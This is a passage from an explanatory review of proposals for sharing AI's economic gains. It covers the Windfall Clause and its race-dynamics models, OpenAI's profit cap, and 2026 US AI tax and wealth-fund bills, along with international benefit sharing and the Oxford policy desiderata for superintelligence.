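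One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because after the first few hundred lawyers the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge. One of the 2020 report's authors agreed, and added that the clause should make the company pay the other side's legal fees and should name one recipient, or a few, so that somebody has a strong reason to sue. These measures would help in an ordinary court case, but not much against a company that bribed or threatened judges and lawmakers, a possibility that O'Keefe and colleagues raised themselves. They suggested choosing courts in stable countries and giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that might help the company in court. But they accepted that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will survive.

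### Would investors go elsewhere?

A company needs a lot of money to build advanced AI, and investors might prefer a rival that hadn't signed the clause. The clause would then handicap the more public-spirited companies. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern, and wrote that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created bad incentives. They tentatively suggested paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new investors a better class of share that had first claim on the windfall.

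Larks, a forum writer who had worked as an equity analyst for five years, argued in the comments on *FHI Report*, the 2020 post announcing the proposal, that paying in shares makes little difference. A company can always sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Larks added that first claim on the money matters mainly in bankruptcy, when a company owes nothing under the clause anyway.

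Exempting new shares would reassure investors but make the clause easy to escape. A start-up could sign while three people owned it, raise money for years by selling exempt shares until the original ones made up only 1% of the company, and then buy those back. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably for the company to issue a special class of shares when it signed, ranking below all others and worth little at the time, and to place them in a trust.

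Larks also argued that the clause would discourage investment. A project that earns 20% before tax would earn only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and the clause's top rate of 50%, which is too little for a risky project. But the top rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. At the 20% rate, the same project would earn 11%. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat and that the report had not dealt adequately with the economic research Larks cited. He thought the benefits probably outweighed this harm.

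### Would the clause slow a race?

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause mainly as a way to share wealth. Other researchers thought that if companies cut corners on safety because the winner takes everything, a promise to share the profits might also make them more careful.

The idea builds on a model from FHI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model uses these quantities:

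- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI does not cause a disaster.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Safety slows a team down, so each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

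Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. The expected value of overtaking is then about s − Δ, while that of staying behind is (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. Overtaking is the better choice if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

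This race is more dangerous when the teams are more hostile to each other and when there are more of them. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a promise to this race. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A new quantity, d, measures how much the firms dislike the causes that receive the money, on the same scale as enmity. At 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If s is now the winner's safety, the expected payoffs are:

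- for the winner, (1 − τd) × s
- for each loser, ((1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)) × s

The difference between the two is (1 − τ) × e × s with the clause and e × s without it. A bigger pledge therefore shrinks the difference, and if the firms pledge the whole prize, they have no reason to race. Each then chooses full safety and expects a payoff of 1 − d.

A firm should join if it expects to do at least as well when every firm joins as it would with no clause. If V is its expected payoff without a clause, and the firms pledge the whole prize, it should join when 1 − d ≥ V.

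With two firms, μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, the winner's safety averages 0.77 without a clause, so the risk of disaster is 23%. Each firm has an even chance of winning, worth 1, or losing, worth 0.5, so its expected payoff without a clause, V, is 0.77 × 0.75, or about 0.58. A firm should accept the full pledge if d is no more than 0.42. If d is 0.3, its expected payoff rises to 0.70 and the risk of disaster disappears. If d is 0.5, its expected payoff falls to 0.50 and it should refuse.

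With five firms instead of two, the risk without a clause rises to 45% and V falls to 0.33. Firms should then join if d is at most 0.67, even if they dislike the donations more than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues found that, in general, firms gain more by joining when the race is more dangerous.

These results depend on a much bigger pledge than the one in the 2020 report, whose illustrative formula takes about 18% of the profit of a company that earns 10% of GWP. With an 18% pledge and d at 0.3, the risk in the two-firm race falls only from 23% to about 20%, and the firms still gain, but very slightly.

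### What the race result depends on

The most demanding assumption is that every company signs. In the model of Bova and colleagues, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has joined, so one holdout blocks it. This makes signing safe, since no firm can be bound while its rivals are free. But all the serious AI companies would have to agree, including those in rival countries. Competition law might also be a problem, as O'Keefe replied when a reader of the 2020 announcement suggested that companies sign on condition that others did.

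The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. An executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated sees the clause as a cost with no safety benefit.

Bova and colleagues checked whether firms would want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, and found that they usually would not. If d is 0.5 or less, a leader not far enough ahead to be fully safe always has some version of the clause worth joining, although it would prefer to renegotiate a smaller pledge. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway gains nothing by joining. But the check covers only the period before anyone wins, and the model assumes that the winner then pays. Once the winner has built its AI safely, paying no longer makes it safer, and this is when Leike's worry about legal fees applies.

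Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argued that in practice the chief executive would decide where the money went. Without the clause, a founder who owns 10% of a company gets 10% of the profits. If the clause takes half the profits, the founder gets 5% to keep and another 50% to give away. A billionaire with strong political views may prefer that, and a rival with opposite views would be even more desperate not to lose the race.

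Bova and colleagues assumed that every firm dislikes the donations equally, whoever wins, so their equations leave out this case. If the winner instead enjoys giving the money away as much as keeping it, and the losers resent those gifts as much as the victory itself, the difference between winning and losing goes back to e × s and the clause does nothing to slow the race. Larks thought the clause would make matters worse, because a normal company's profits go to a broad group of shareholders that may include its rivals' executives.

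A commenter pointed out that the distributors sketched in the 2020 report were independent of the company. Larks replied that the criticism was of how companies would probably implement the idea, with managers having great freedom to decide who ran the trust. Larks proposed fixing the beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones for every company. O'Keefe and colleagues had left that choice open and had suggested giving companies some influence over the spending to win their support. The clause might ease a race or intensify it, depending on how these details are settled.

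### Did any company sign?

No AI company is publicly known to have signed the clause. In March 2023, Larks had not heard of any firm that had signed such a clause and set up a legally binding trust to go with it. A secret signatory is unlikely, because the main benefit to a company was good publicity.

The 2020 announcement said that O'Keefe would spend the coming months discussing the idea with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies and charities concerned with responsible AI. He and his co-authors considered the project urgent, but they wrote that they were not very confident companies should adopt the clause. They offered it as a starting point for discussion.

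### The rise and fall of OpenAI's profit cap

The closest thing to a test was OpenAI, whose structure O'Keefe and colleagues cited as a precedent. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could take money from investors but limited what they could earn. It announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company.

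Unlike the Windfall Clause, the cap limited each investor's return, whatever the size of the company's profits, and the excess went to OpenAI's parent organisation instead of an outside distributor.

OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and negotiated each cap individually. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100-fold cap did not apply to it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post on how the terms worked, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cap in "single digits" by 2021. Up to that point, the cap was falling as the company grew, much as its founders had predicted.

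The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had loosened its profit cap, which would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the caps and give everyone ordinary shares. It said that a capped structure had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

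The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's board.

The foundation exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a stake that also gave it a share of ordinary ones. Suppose investors' caps had totaled $1 trillion. If the company eventually produced $1.2 trillion for its owners, the foundation would have received $200 billion under the old arrangement, compared with $312 billion from a 26% stake. If the company produced $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $2.6 trillion from the stake plus whatever the extra share rights were worth. The foundation therefore gave up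 the most in the case Bostrom and O'Keefe had worried about, where profits are extreme.

The timing also supports the fear that companies become less willing to keep such promises as large profits become more likely. In 2019 a 100-fold return seemed fanciful. By the spring of 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and a stake bought at a valuation of $3 billion would have reached the cap if later share sales had not diluted it. New investors also pressed for change. SoftBank, the Japanese group leading that year's $40 billion funding round, reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of December. O'Keefe and colleagues had feared this kind of pressure when they wrote that investors might prefer companies without a clause.

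But OpenAI owed the money to the nonprofit that controlled it, not to an outsider, so the same board acted for both parties. The main outside check came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated conditions before letting the plan go ahead. A Windfall Clause would have given an independent distributor the right to refuse the plan, though its trustees might not have used that right. They could reasonably have chosen $130 billion in shares over a claim that would pay only if the company became one of the richest in history.

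## What other ways of sharing the gains from AI were proposed?

Alternatives to the Windfall Clause include shares, taxes, public funds and schemes to give poorer countries access to AI. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, gave up a claim on extreme profits in exchange for shares. The alternatives differ in who pays, when payment starts, who receives the gains, who controls the money and whether a legislature has to act first.

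### Why not just tax the windfall?

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that an elected government often has a better claim than a private body to decide who gets the windfall from AI, and is probably better at collecting it. They were open to governments taxing the windfall, and noted that no private contract could stop a state from doing so.

"The Windfall Clause" favored a voluntary promise mainly because taxing an AI windfall by law and sharing the proceeds worldwide did not seem politically feasible. A company could sign the clause without waiting for any government, and it might want to because a donation earns goodwill that a tax payment does not.

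They also feared that a company with a windfall would lobby hard against a new tax. A law passed early would avoid that problem too, but a later legislature could repeal it, whereas a company cannot cancel a binding contract on its own.

Their last argument was that the money from a tax would probably stay mostly in the country that collected it. If an American company earned the $5 trillion in the report's main example, and all of it was taxable in the United States, the ordinary corporate tax of 21% would raise $1.05 trillion, more than twice the $488 billion due under the clause. But the American government would probably spend nearly all of it on Americans. Other countries would have to find their own way to tax the company, and many could not. O'Keefe and colleagues added that the best charities do more good per dollar than governments, which tend to fund projects at home even when the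 same money would achieve more abroad.

A company that owed both a windfall tax and payments under the clause might pay too much, so *The Windfall Clause* tentatively suggested that a suitable tax could replace the clause. It argued that a well-designed global tax should do so, but a badly designed national one should not. Since nobody could write that distinction into a contract in advance, an independent body would judge each tax when a signatory asked.

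This case for the clause looks weaker now than in 2020, because its main advantage was supposed to be that companies would agree to it, and none is known to have done so. The doubt about global sharing has held up better, since the main American proposals of 2026 would keep the money in the United States.

### The AI taxes of 2026

Three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, introduced the most detailed of the new taxes in the summer of 2026. As Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes it, a large AI company would calculate its tax in two ways and pay whichever came to more:

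- 2% of the value of the tokens its models process, a token being the small unit of text or other data that a model works with
- 3% of its revenue from AI services and from certain dealings with affiliated companies

The first calculation gives the higher figure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. That could happen if a company gave its AI away or sold it cheaply to a related business. The rates would apply while unemployment was at 5% or below, and would rise as unemployment rose. The money would create jobs in fields such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

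This tax would start much sooner than the Windfall Clause. An AI laboratory with $50 billion in revenue and no profit would owe at least $1.5 billion under the House bill and nothing under the clause. The bill would also apply to an industry of many mid-sized companies, which the clause handles badly.

A tax on revenue ignores what a company spends. If the same laboratory made a profit of $5 billion, the tax would take 30% of it. The link to unemployment is also crude, because an ordinary recession would raise the rates even if AI had nothing to do with the lost jobs, and AI could depress wages for years without raising unemployment much.

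Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a similar measure, a 3% federal tax on the revenue from using AI models. The government would redistribute the proceeds in some way. He said the tax was against his own economic interest but a reasonable solution.

*Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he went further in June 2026, writing that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government might need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains could pay for it. The same day, Anthropic published a plan for responding to three levels of unemployment: 5%, 10%, and an unprecedented level that it did not specify. The plan reserved basic income and public shareholdings for the third level. Unemployment was then 4.3%, below the first level.

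Basic income was an old idea by then, and O'Keefe and colleagues had been unenthusiastic about making it the only use for a windfall. They cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had found that malaria prevention and some other health programmes did more good per dollar than giving people cash. People who each receive a small sum are also unlikely to pay for things that everyone shares, such as basic research. Because basic income goes to everyone, it is also a poor way to help the particular people whom AI has harmed.

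Senator Ron Wyden proposed changing the tax treatment of AI data centres and adding a new excise tax, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax based partly on the energy data centres use. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, supported taxing both tokens and robots. He thought the tax system encourages employers to replace people with machines, and he warned that the government would need a new source of revenue if fewer people worked and paid income tax.

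Congress has not passed any of these taxes. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposals, neither answered.

### The Sovereign Automation Fund

The public could also become part-owners of AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues discussed an existing proposal for this, the "Sovereign Automation Fund", in which a government or a nonprofit would acquire shares in AI companies. A group of people, perhaps everyone in the world, would receive the dividends and the right to vote the shares. Nobody could sell or give away their vote.

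The fund would affect who controls AI, which the clause was never meant to do. The clause shares a company's profits but leaves the company in control of its AI, and even a version that paid out in shares would use non-voting shares. O'Keefe and his co-authors admitted that this might be unacceptable to people who object to private control of such a powerful technology, and they left the question of control for others to settle.

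Another advantage they saw was that the fund would own shares from the start, so companies would get used to it while the sums were small. The clause, by contrast, would require companies to pay almost nothing for years and then a great deal, and a company close to a windfall might resist it more strongly.

They also raised several objections:

- **Cost to the company.** An obligation that starts now is more expensive than one that will probably never arise, so companies would be less willing to accept it.
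- **Resistance from directors.** A company can adopt a "poison pill", which floods the market with cheap new shares for everyone except an unwelcome buyer. Pills commonly take effect when a buyer reaches 10% to 15%, much less than the fund would need for real influence.
- **Competition law.** A fund that held and managed large stakes in several rival companies might attract the attention of competition authorities.
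- **Price.** Big stakes in technology companies are extremely expensive, and at some companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, the share structure prevents an outsider from buying control at all.

A government could avoid most of this by taking the shares instead of buying them. But O'Keefe and colleagues expected fierce opposition to anything that looked like expropriation. In the United States, owners could also argue in court that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation.

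They were not much more hopeful about breaking up a dominant AI company. American competition law forbids certain ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, but not monopoly itself. If AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, a company could dominate the industry without breaking any rule.

### Senator Sanders's bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take the shares. His bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies, which they would pay in stock. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* sets out the main terms:

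- **Who pays:** companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.
- **When:** 90 days after the bill becomes law, or within 90 days of the date when a newer company first meets the definition.
- **Who controls the shares:** a commission of seven, with no more than four from one party. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.
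- **Who benefits:** Americans. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year in direct payments and other measures to raise living standards.

A company that also had other lines of business would have to split them off within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, adds that the two businesses could not share directors, own each other's shares or lend to each other. A company that failed to hand over its stock would face a $1 million penalty on top of what it owed. To help the tax authorities find such companies, anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report it.

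Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But a fund of that size requires companies worth $14 trillion in all, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies named most often in coverage of the bill, were together worth less than $2 trillion. Most of the money would therefore have to come from other companies, probably including AI chip makers and data centre owners. Unlike a clause signed only by AI laboratories, the levy would apply to chip makers such as Nvidia.

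The payments might also be hard to keep up. Fast-growing technology companies often pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund might need to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold a twentieth of its holding every year, the public's half would shrink to a quarter in about 14 years. If the companies lost half their value, the yearly payment would fall to around $500. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but as half-owners they would bear half of any losses, contrary to the summary's claim that the companies would bear them.

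The $200 million threshold is the weakest part of the Sanders bill's design. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would keep all its shares, while one with $200 million would lose half of them. The Windfall Clause's formula avoids any such sudden charge. Investors would expect the bill's levy and pay less for shares in promising small companies.

Control is as important in the bill as money. In a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the American people. With exactly half the votes, the commission could stop a shareholder resolution, but it would need support from other owners to pass one. Its mandate would be to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and the fund's solvency. These aims will sometimes conflict, such as when a safer product is less profitable.

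Sanders justified the levy by arguing that AI companies had built their models on other people's work. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. That reasoning supports paying the whole world, since the books, songs and computer code came from everywhere. Split among eight billion people, the $350 billion would come to about $44 each.

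David Sacks, previously the White House's senior adviser on AI, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", the objection that O'Keefe and colleagues had predicted for any such plan. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that the sovereign funds of Norway and Alaska are poor precedents because they hold revenue from resources that the state already owned or controlled. He also warned that a government cannot regulate, investigate and buy from AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, thought 50% was too low and expected full nationalisation.

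The bill has not become law. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) reported that Sanders did not expect it to pass a Republican Congress and wanted to make AI an issue in that year's elections.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Two months earlier, in April 2026, OpenAI had made a milder proposal for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds shares and uses the returns for citizens. Every citizen would have a stake in the growth from AI, including people with no investments of their own.

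OpenAI was already discussing a version of this with the government. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that the talks had gone on for more than a year, and that Sam Altman reportedly first raised the idea in 2025. President Trump was receptive. In June he told reporters he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution", and he remarked that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics in some ways, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). The essential difference was that Trump had voluntary stakes in mind.

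In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped that other AI laboratories would give similar stakes. The shares might go into "Trump accounts", the government's investment accounts for children, or into another fund for American households.

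At the time, investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a 5% stake was worth about $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5% of that every year, as the Sanders bill would require, each person would get about $6.

Reports differ on what Altman offered Sanders when they met that June. The Next Web describes an offer of 5% of OpenAI's profits, which Sanders dismissed as an attempt to buy off the public. A share of profits would be worth much less than a share of the company as long as OpenAI made little or no profit.

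Investors who spoke to Axios were also unimpressed. One, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, saw the offer as a way to win favour with the administration. The timing gave some support to that view, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in that decision, whereas under the Windfall Clause the money would go to a separate distributor with no say over what a company may release.

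No agreement is publicly known. The government took its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on chip subsidies, but a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but the order did not mention AI, and DeHaven points out that an executive order cannot create such a fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part.

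### Did the American plans draw on the Oxford work?

There is little evidence that the American plans of 2026 descend from the Windfall Clause, though they resemble it. The summary of Sanders's bill says that the idea is not original, quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in support, and cites as a model the Alaska Permanent Fund, which paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. It does not mention Oxford or the clause.

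OpenAI has a closer connection, since it helped fund the 2020 report and employed O'Keefe when the report came out, so at least some people there knew about the clause. That does not show that the public wealth fund came from the clause, and the two are quite different. Under the clause, companies would pay only once they made extreme profits, and the money would go to people around the world. The fund would hold shares from the start and pay Americans. Sovereign wealth funds were a familiar model long before either proposal, and O'Keefe and colleagues used them as a precedent.

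### Sharing between countries

GovAI researchers kept working on the international side of the problem. In *Democratising AI* (March 2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues identified four things AI companies meant when they promised to "democratise" the technology: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, spreading the profits, and giving more people a say in decisions about it.

Profit democratisation meant distributing broadly and fairly the value that goes to the organisations that build and control advanced AI. One aim was to stop the gap between leading and lagging countries from growing. Another was to compensate the people whose writing, art and code was used to train the models, which Sanders also argued for three years later.

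Seger and colleagues reviewed existing options rather than proposing a new scheme. They listed philanthropy, which is unreliable and can worsen inequality if badly managed, and taxation, which might not be enough if one company captured a huge share of the profits. They presented the Windfall Clause as a middle way. They also suggested licensed data sets, so that artists and writers would be paid when a company trained a model on their work. They thought a broader profit-sharing scheme might have to cover what the model earned afterwards, since a licence fee pays only for the training.

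A second paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), proposed sharing the technology itself. Ho and colleagues, who included GovAI's Robert Trager, sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that would develop or acquire advanced AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Member states and development programmes would pool resources to fund it. It would work with the leading AI companies on the technology, and with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people needed.

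Ho and colleagues reasoned that companies have little incentive to design products for poor customers and may restrict access to their models to stop rivals from copying them, which would prevent some valuable uses. More speculatively, they thought a trusted joint body might ease the rivalry between states over AI by giving countries without a leading company a legitimate way to get access.

GovAI returned to the subject in 2025 with *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues. They described three things a country or company can share: the resources needed to build and run AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and the money earned from AI. They also distinguished three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries to grow, letting them make their own technological choices, and serving the foreign policy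 of the country that shares.

The last motive gives rich countries a selfish reason to take part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of possible AI treaties, notes that an offer of AI technology could persuade countries outside the leading group to sign a safety agreement. Citing Dennis and colleagues, it adds that leading countries might also like this as a way to win a larger share of the world market. The drawback is that only countries that sign would receive the benefit, whereas the Windfall Clause had no such condition.

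Academic work on the subject has drawn on both papers. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), for example, cites both Ho and colleagues and Dennis and colleagues. These citations are a firmer link than any between Oxford and the plans in Washington.

### Can sharing access be dangerous?

A country or person given access to a powerful AI system may be able to do harm with it, whereas cash from AI profits does not directly give a country any new technical ability.

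Seger and colleagues gave the example of AI for drug discovery. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from using such a tool, but someone could easily use it to design poisons for chemical weapons. Sharing computing power raises a similar problem, because limits on it are one way to stop malicious people from building or modifying large models.

Restricted access is also hard to maintain. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to academics and others case by case, to prevent misuse. About a week later the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leaked online. Google researchers described a technique for generating images but withheld the code because people might use it to mislead. Within 11 days, one person rebuilt the technique for a freely available model and published it.

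This objection is serious for the most dangerous systems, but it does not rule out sharing their benefits. Seger and colleagues suggested that a trusted user could run a risky system on everyone's behalf, so that a laboratory would keep control of the drug-discovery tool and the medicines would go to anyone who needed them. A company can also let people use a model over the internet without handing it over, or release it in stages and watch for misuse. But a country that only rents access to AI can lose it whenever the owner changes its mind, which is why some poorer countries would rather have the means to build their own.

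### The Windfall Trust

In the 2020 report, the Windfall Trust was one of three possible distributors, the one that would make every living person an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a government might seize it, and suggested setting up several trusts in different countries so that signatories could stop paying one that had been seized and pay the others. They also imagined that the trust might use its money to buy a signatory company or its assets at a generous price. Some of the windfall would then go back to the company's investors, which could make the promise easier for them to accept but would leave less for everyone else.

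The Windfall Trust is now the name of a real organisation, which began as a project of the Future of Life Institute. It took its name and first purpose from the clause, and set out to design an institution that could share an AI windfall with the whole world. Its work has since broadened to economic policy in general. Its Windfall Policy Atlas catalogues measures that governments could use if AI disrupts jobs and incomes.

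### How the proposals compare

The table lists the Windfall Clause alongside the main alternatives. The Frontier AI Collaborative is the only one that would share AI systems instead of money or company stock.

| Proposal | Who pays | When payment starts | Who receives | Who controls the money or shares | Must a legislature act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | When yearly profit passes 0.1% of gross world product, with large sums due above 1% | Potentially everyone in the world | An independent distributor | No |
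| Sovereign Automation Fund | Whoever finances the shares | When the fund acquires shares | A chosen group, perhaps everyone in the world | The same group, by voting | Only if a government takes part |
| House token tax | Large AI companies | At once, with rates that rise with unemployment | Americans, through job creation | The federal government | Yes |
| Amodei's 3% tax | AI companies | When they earn revenue from their models | Not specified | The federal government | Yes |
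| Sanders bill | Owners of companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI receipts | Within 90 days | Americans | A commission of seven | Yes |
| OpenAI's reported 5% stake | OpenAI's owners, and those of other laboratories that join | When the shares change hands | American households | Not settled | Probably |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states and development programmes | When states set it up | People whom the market serves badly | The collaborative | Probably, to approve membership and funding |

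## What did the Oxford work on superintelligence recommend?

Much of FHI's writing on superintelligence argues for a way of looking at the problem. Its requests range from rules that a civil servant could write in a week to questions that might occupy a university department for years. It seldom specifies who should do what, unlike the schemes for sharing AI's gains, in which a company signs an agreement, a legislature sets a tax or a fund buys shares.

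These requests fall into three grades. A draftable request specifies who must do what, so an official could turn it into a rule or a programme. A direction sets out which way policy should move, but not who should act or how. A question is a request for more research first.

### A method for people who disagree

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming this century. They assumed this without arguing for it. In their scenario, cheap machines can do almost all human work, including scientific research, and economic growth speeds up enormously. Their chapter began as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016).

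People disagree about what policy is for, and Bostrom and his co-authors did not want to defend one political theory, so they borrowed the idea of a vector field from mathematics. A vector field attaches an arrow to every point on a map, much as a weather chart shows the wind at each place. In their version, each point is a political view, and its arrow shows how someone who holds that view should shift it as superintelligence approaches.

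In the chapter's notation, someone who gives economic equality an emphasis of X today should give it an emphasis of f(X) in the special circumstances of advanced AI. Suppose a libertarian rates equality at 1 out of 10 and a socialist rates it at 7. Applying the method might show that both should move up, the libertarian to 3 and the socialist to 8, without settling which of them is right.

This approach works only if the arrows form a pattern. If every ideology needed its own unrelated answer, f would be just a lookup table, and the argument about values would start again. Bostrom and colleagues claimed to find some patterns, and they left out any change that would defeat itself if everyone made it. For example, two rivals might each have more reason than usual to harm the other, but nobody would want a general policy of more attacks.

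### Twelve criteria

The patterns became twelve criteria for judging any plan, under four headings.

| Heading | Criterion | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives, and useful products reach people soon |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Developers can make AI behave as intended without great cost or delay, and they work cautiously |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation | If only drastic measures can prevent a global catastrophe, somebody takes them in time |
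| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems keep order and adapt to rapid change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone who bears the risk gets a share of the gains |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Society meets a wide range of aims that would cost it a minute fraction of its resources |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power do not concentrate or change hands more than they need to |
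| Population | Mind crime prevention | Nobody mistreats digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | Societies coordinate decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers can rethink basic assumptions and follow the technology |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act fast worldwide, or can slow AI down until they are ready |
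| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms can change to fit new circumstances |

Bostrom and colleagues argued that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence because everyone bears its risks. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still die if superintelligence destroyed humanity, and nobody could compensate her afterwards, so fairness requires that she share in the gains if things go well. They generalised this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. They also warned that charging inventors for the risks they create, without rewarding them for the benefits they spread, could produce worse incentives than doing neither.

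Adaptability, a less comfortable recommendation, would mean reconsidering some existing norms. Consent makes many transactions acceptable that would otherwise be wrong, but an AI might become persuasive enough to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. The chapter suggests that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. Bostrom and his co-authors also ask whether political participation would keep its value if an AI understood people's preferences better than elections reveal them. They offered these as examples and did not endorse a particular change.

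The list's weakness is that its criteria conflict and have no weights. A ten-year pause in AI development might do well on safety and badly on expeditious progress. A body strong enough to stop a global catastrophe would do badly on continuity, because it would concentrate power. Officials told that a dozen aims all deserve more emphasis still don't know which to sacrifice, so two of them could apply the whole list carefully and reach opposite decisions.

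The chapter offers a direction rather than a concrete proposal. It describes concrete proposals as a task for further research and says they would have to suit the particular government or company. The abstract of the earlier version says much the same. The Windfall Clause shows how much work that left. To turn something like universal benefit into a scheme, O'Keefe and colleagues had to specify a payer, a trigger, a formula and a recipient.

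### Why a vast surplus makes sharing cheap

The chapter's best argument for officials is the size of the potential gains. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost $304 trillion a year. For 5% of gross world product (GWP) to cover that, GWP would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 times the rounded 2026 figure of $120 trillion. At the 2026 level, 5% of GWP shared among eight billion people would give each person only $750 a year.

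Growth of that size takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after machines reach human level, the economy might double every year or even every month.

At that point the usual objections to a basic income are much weaker, because the payment is generous and the tax is small. Bostrom and colleagues give a second example, in which one state is so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether this state gave anything would matter enormously, while the difference between 0.1% and 10% might hardly matter. They call the desired quality epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. They conclude that in a very rich world, it is more important to rule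 out zero generosity than to raise the average.

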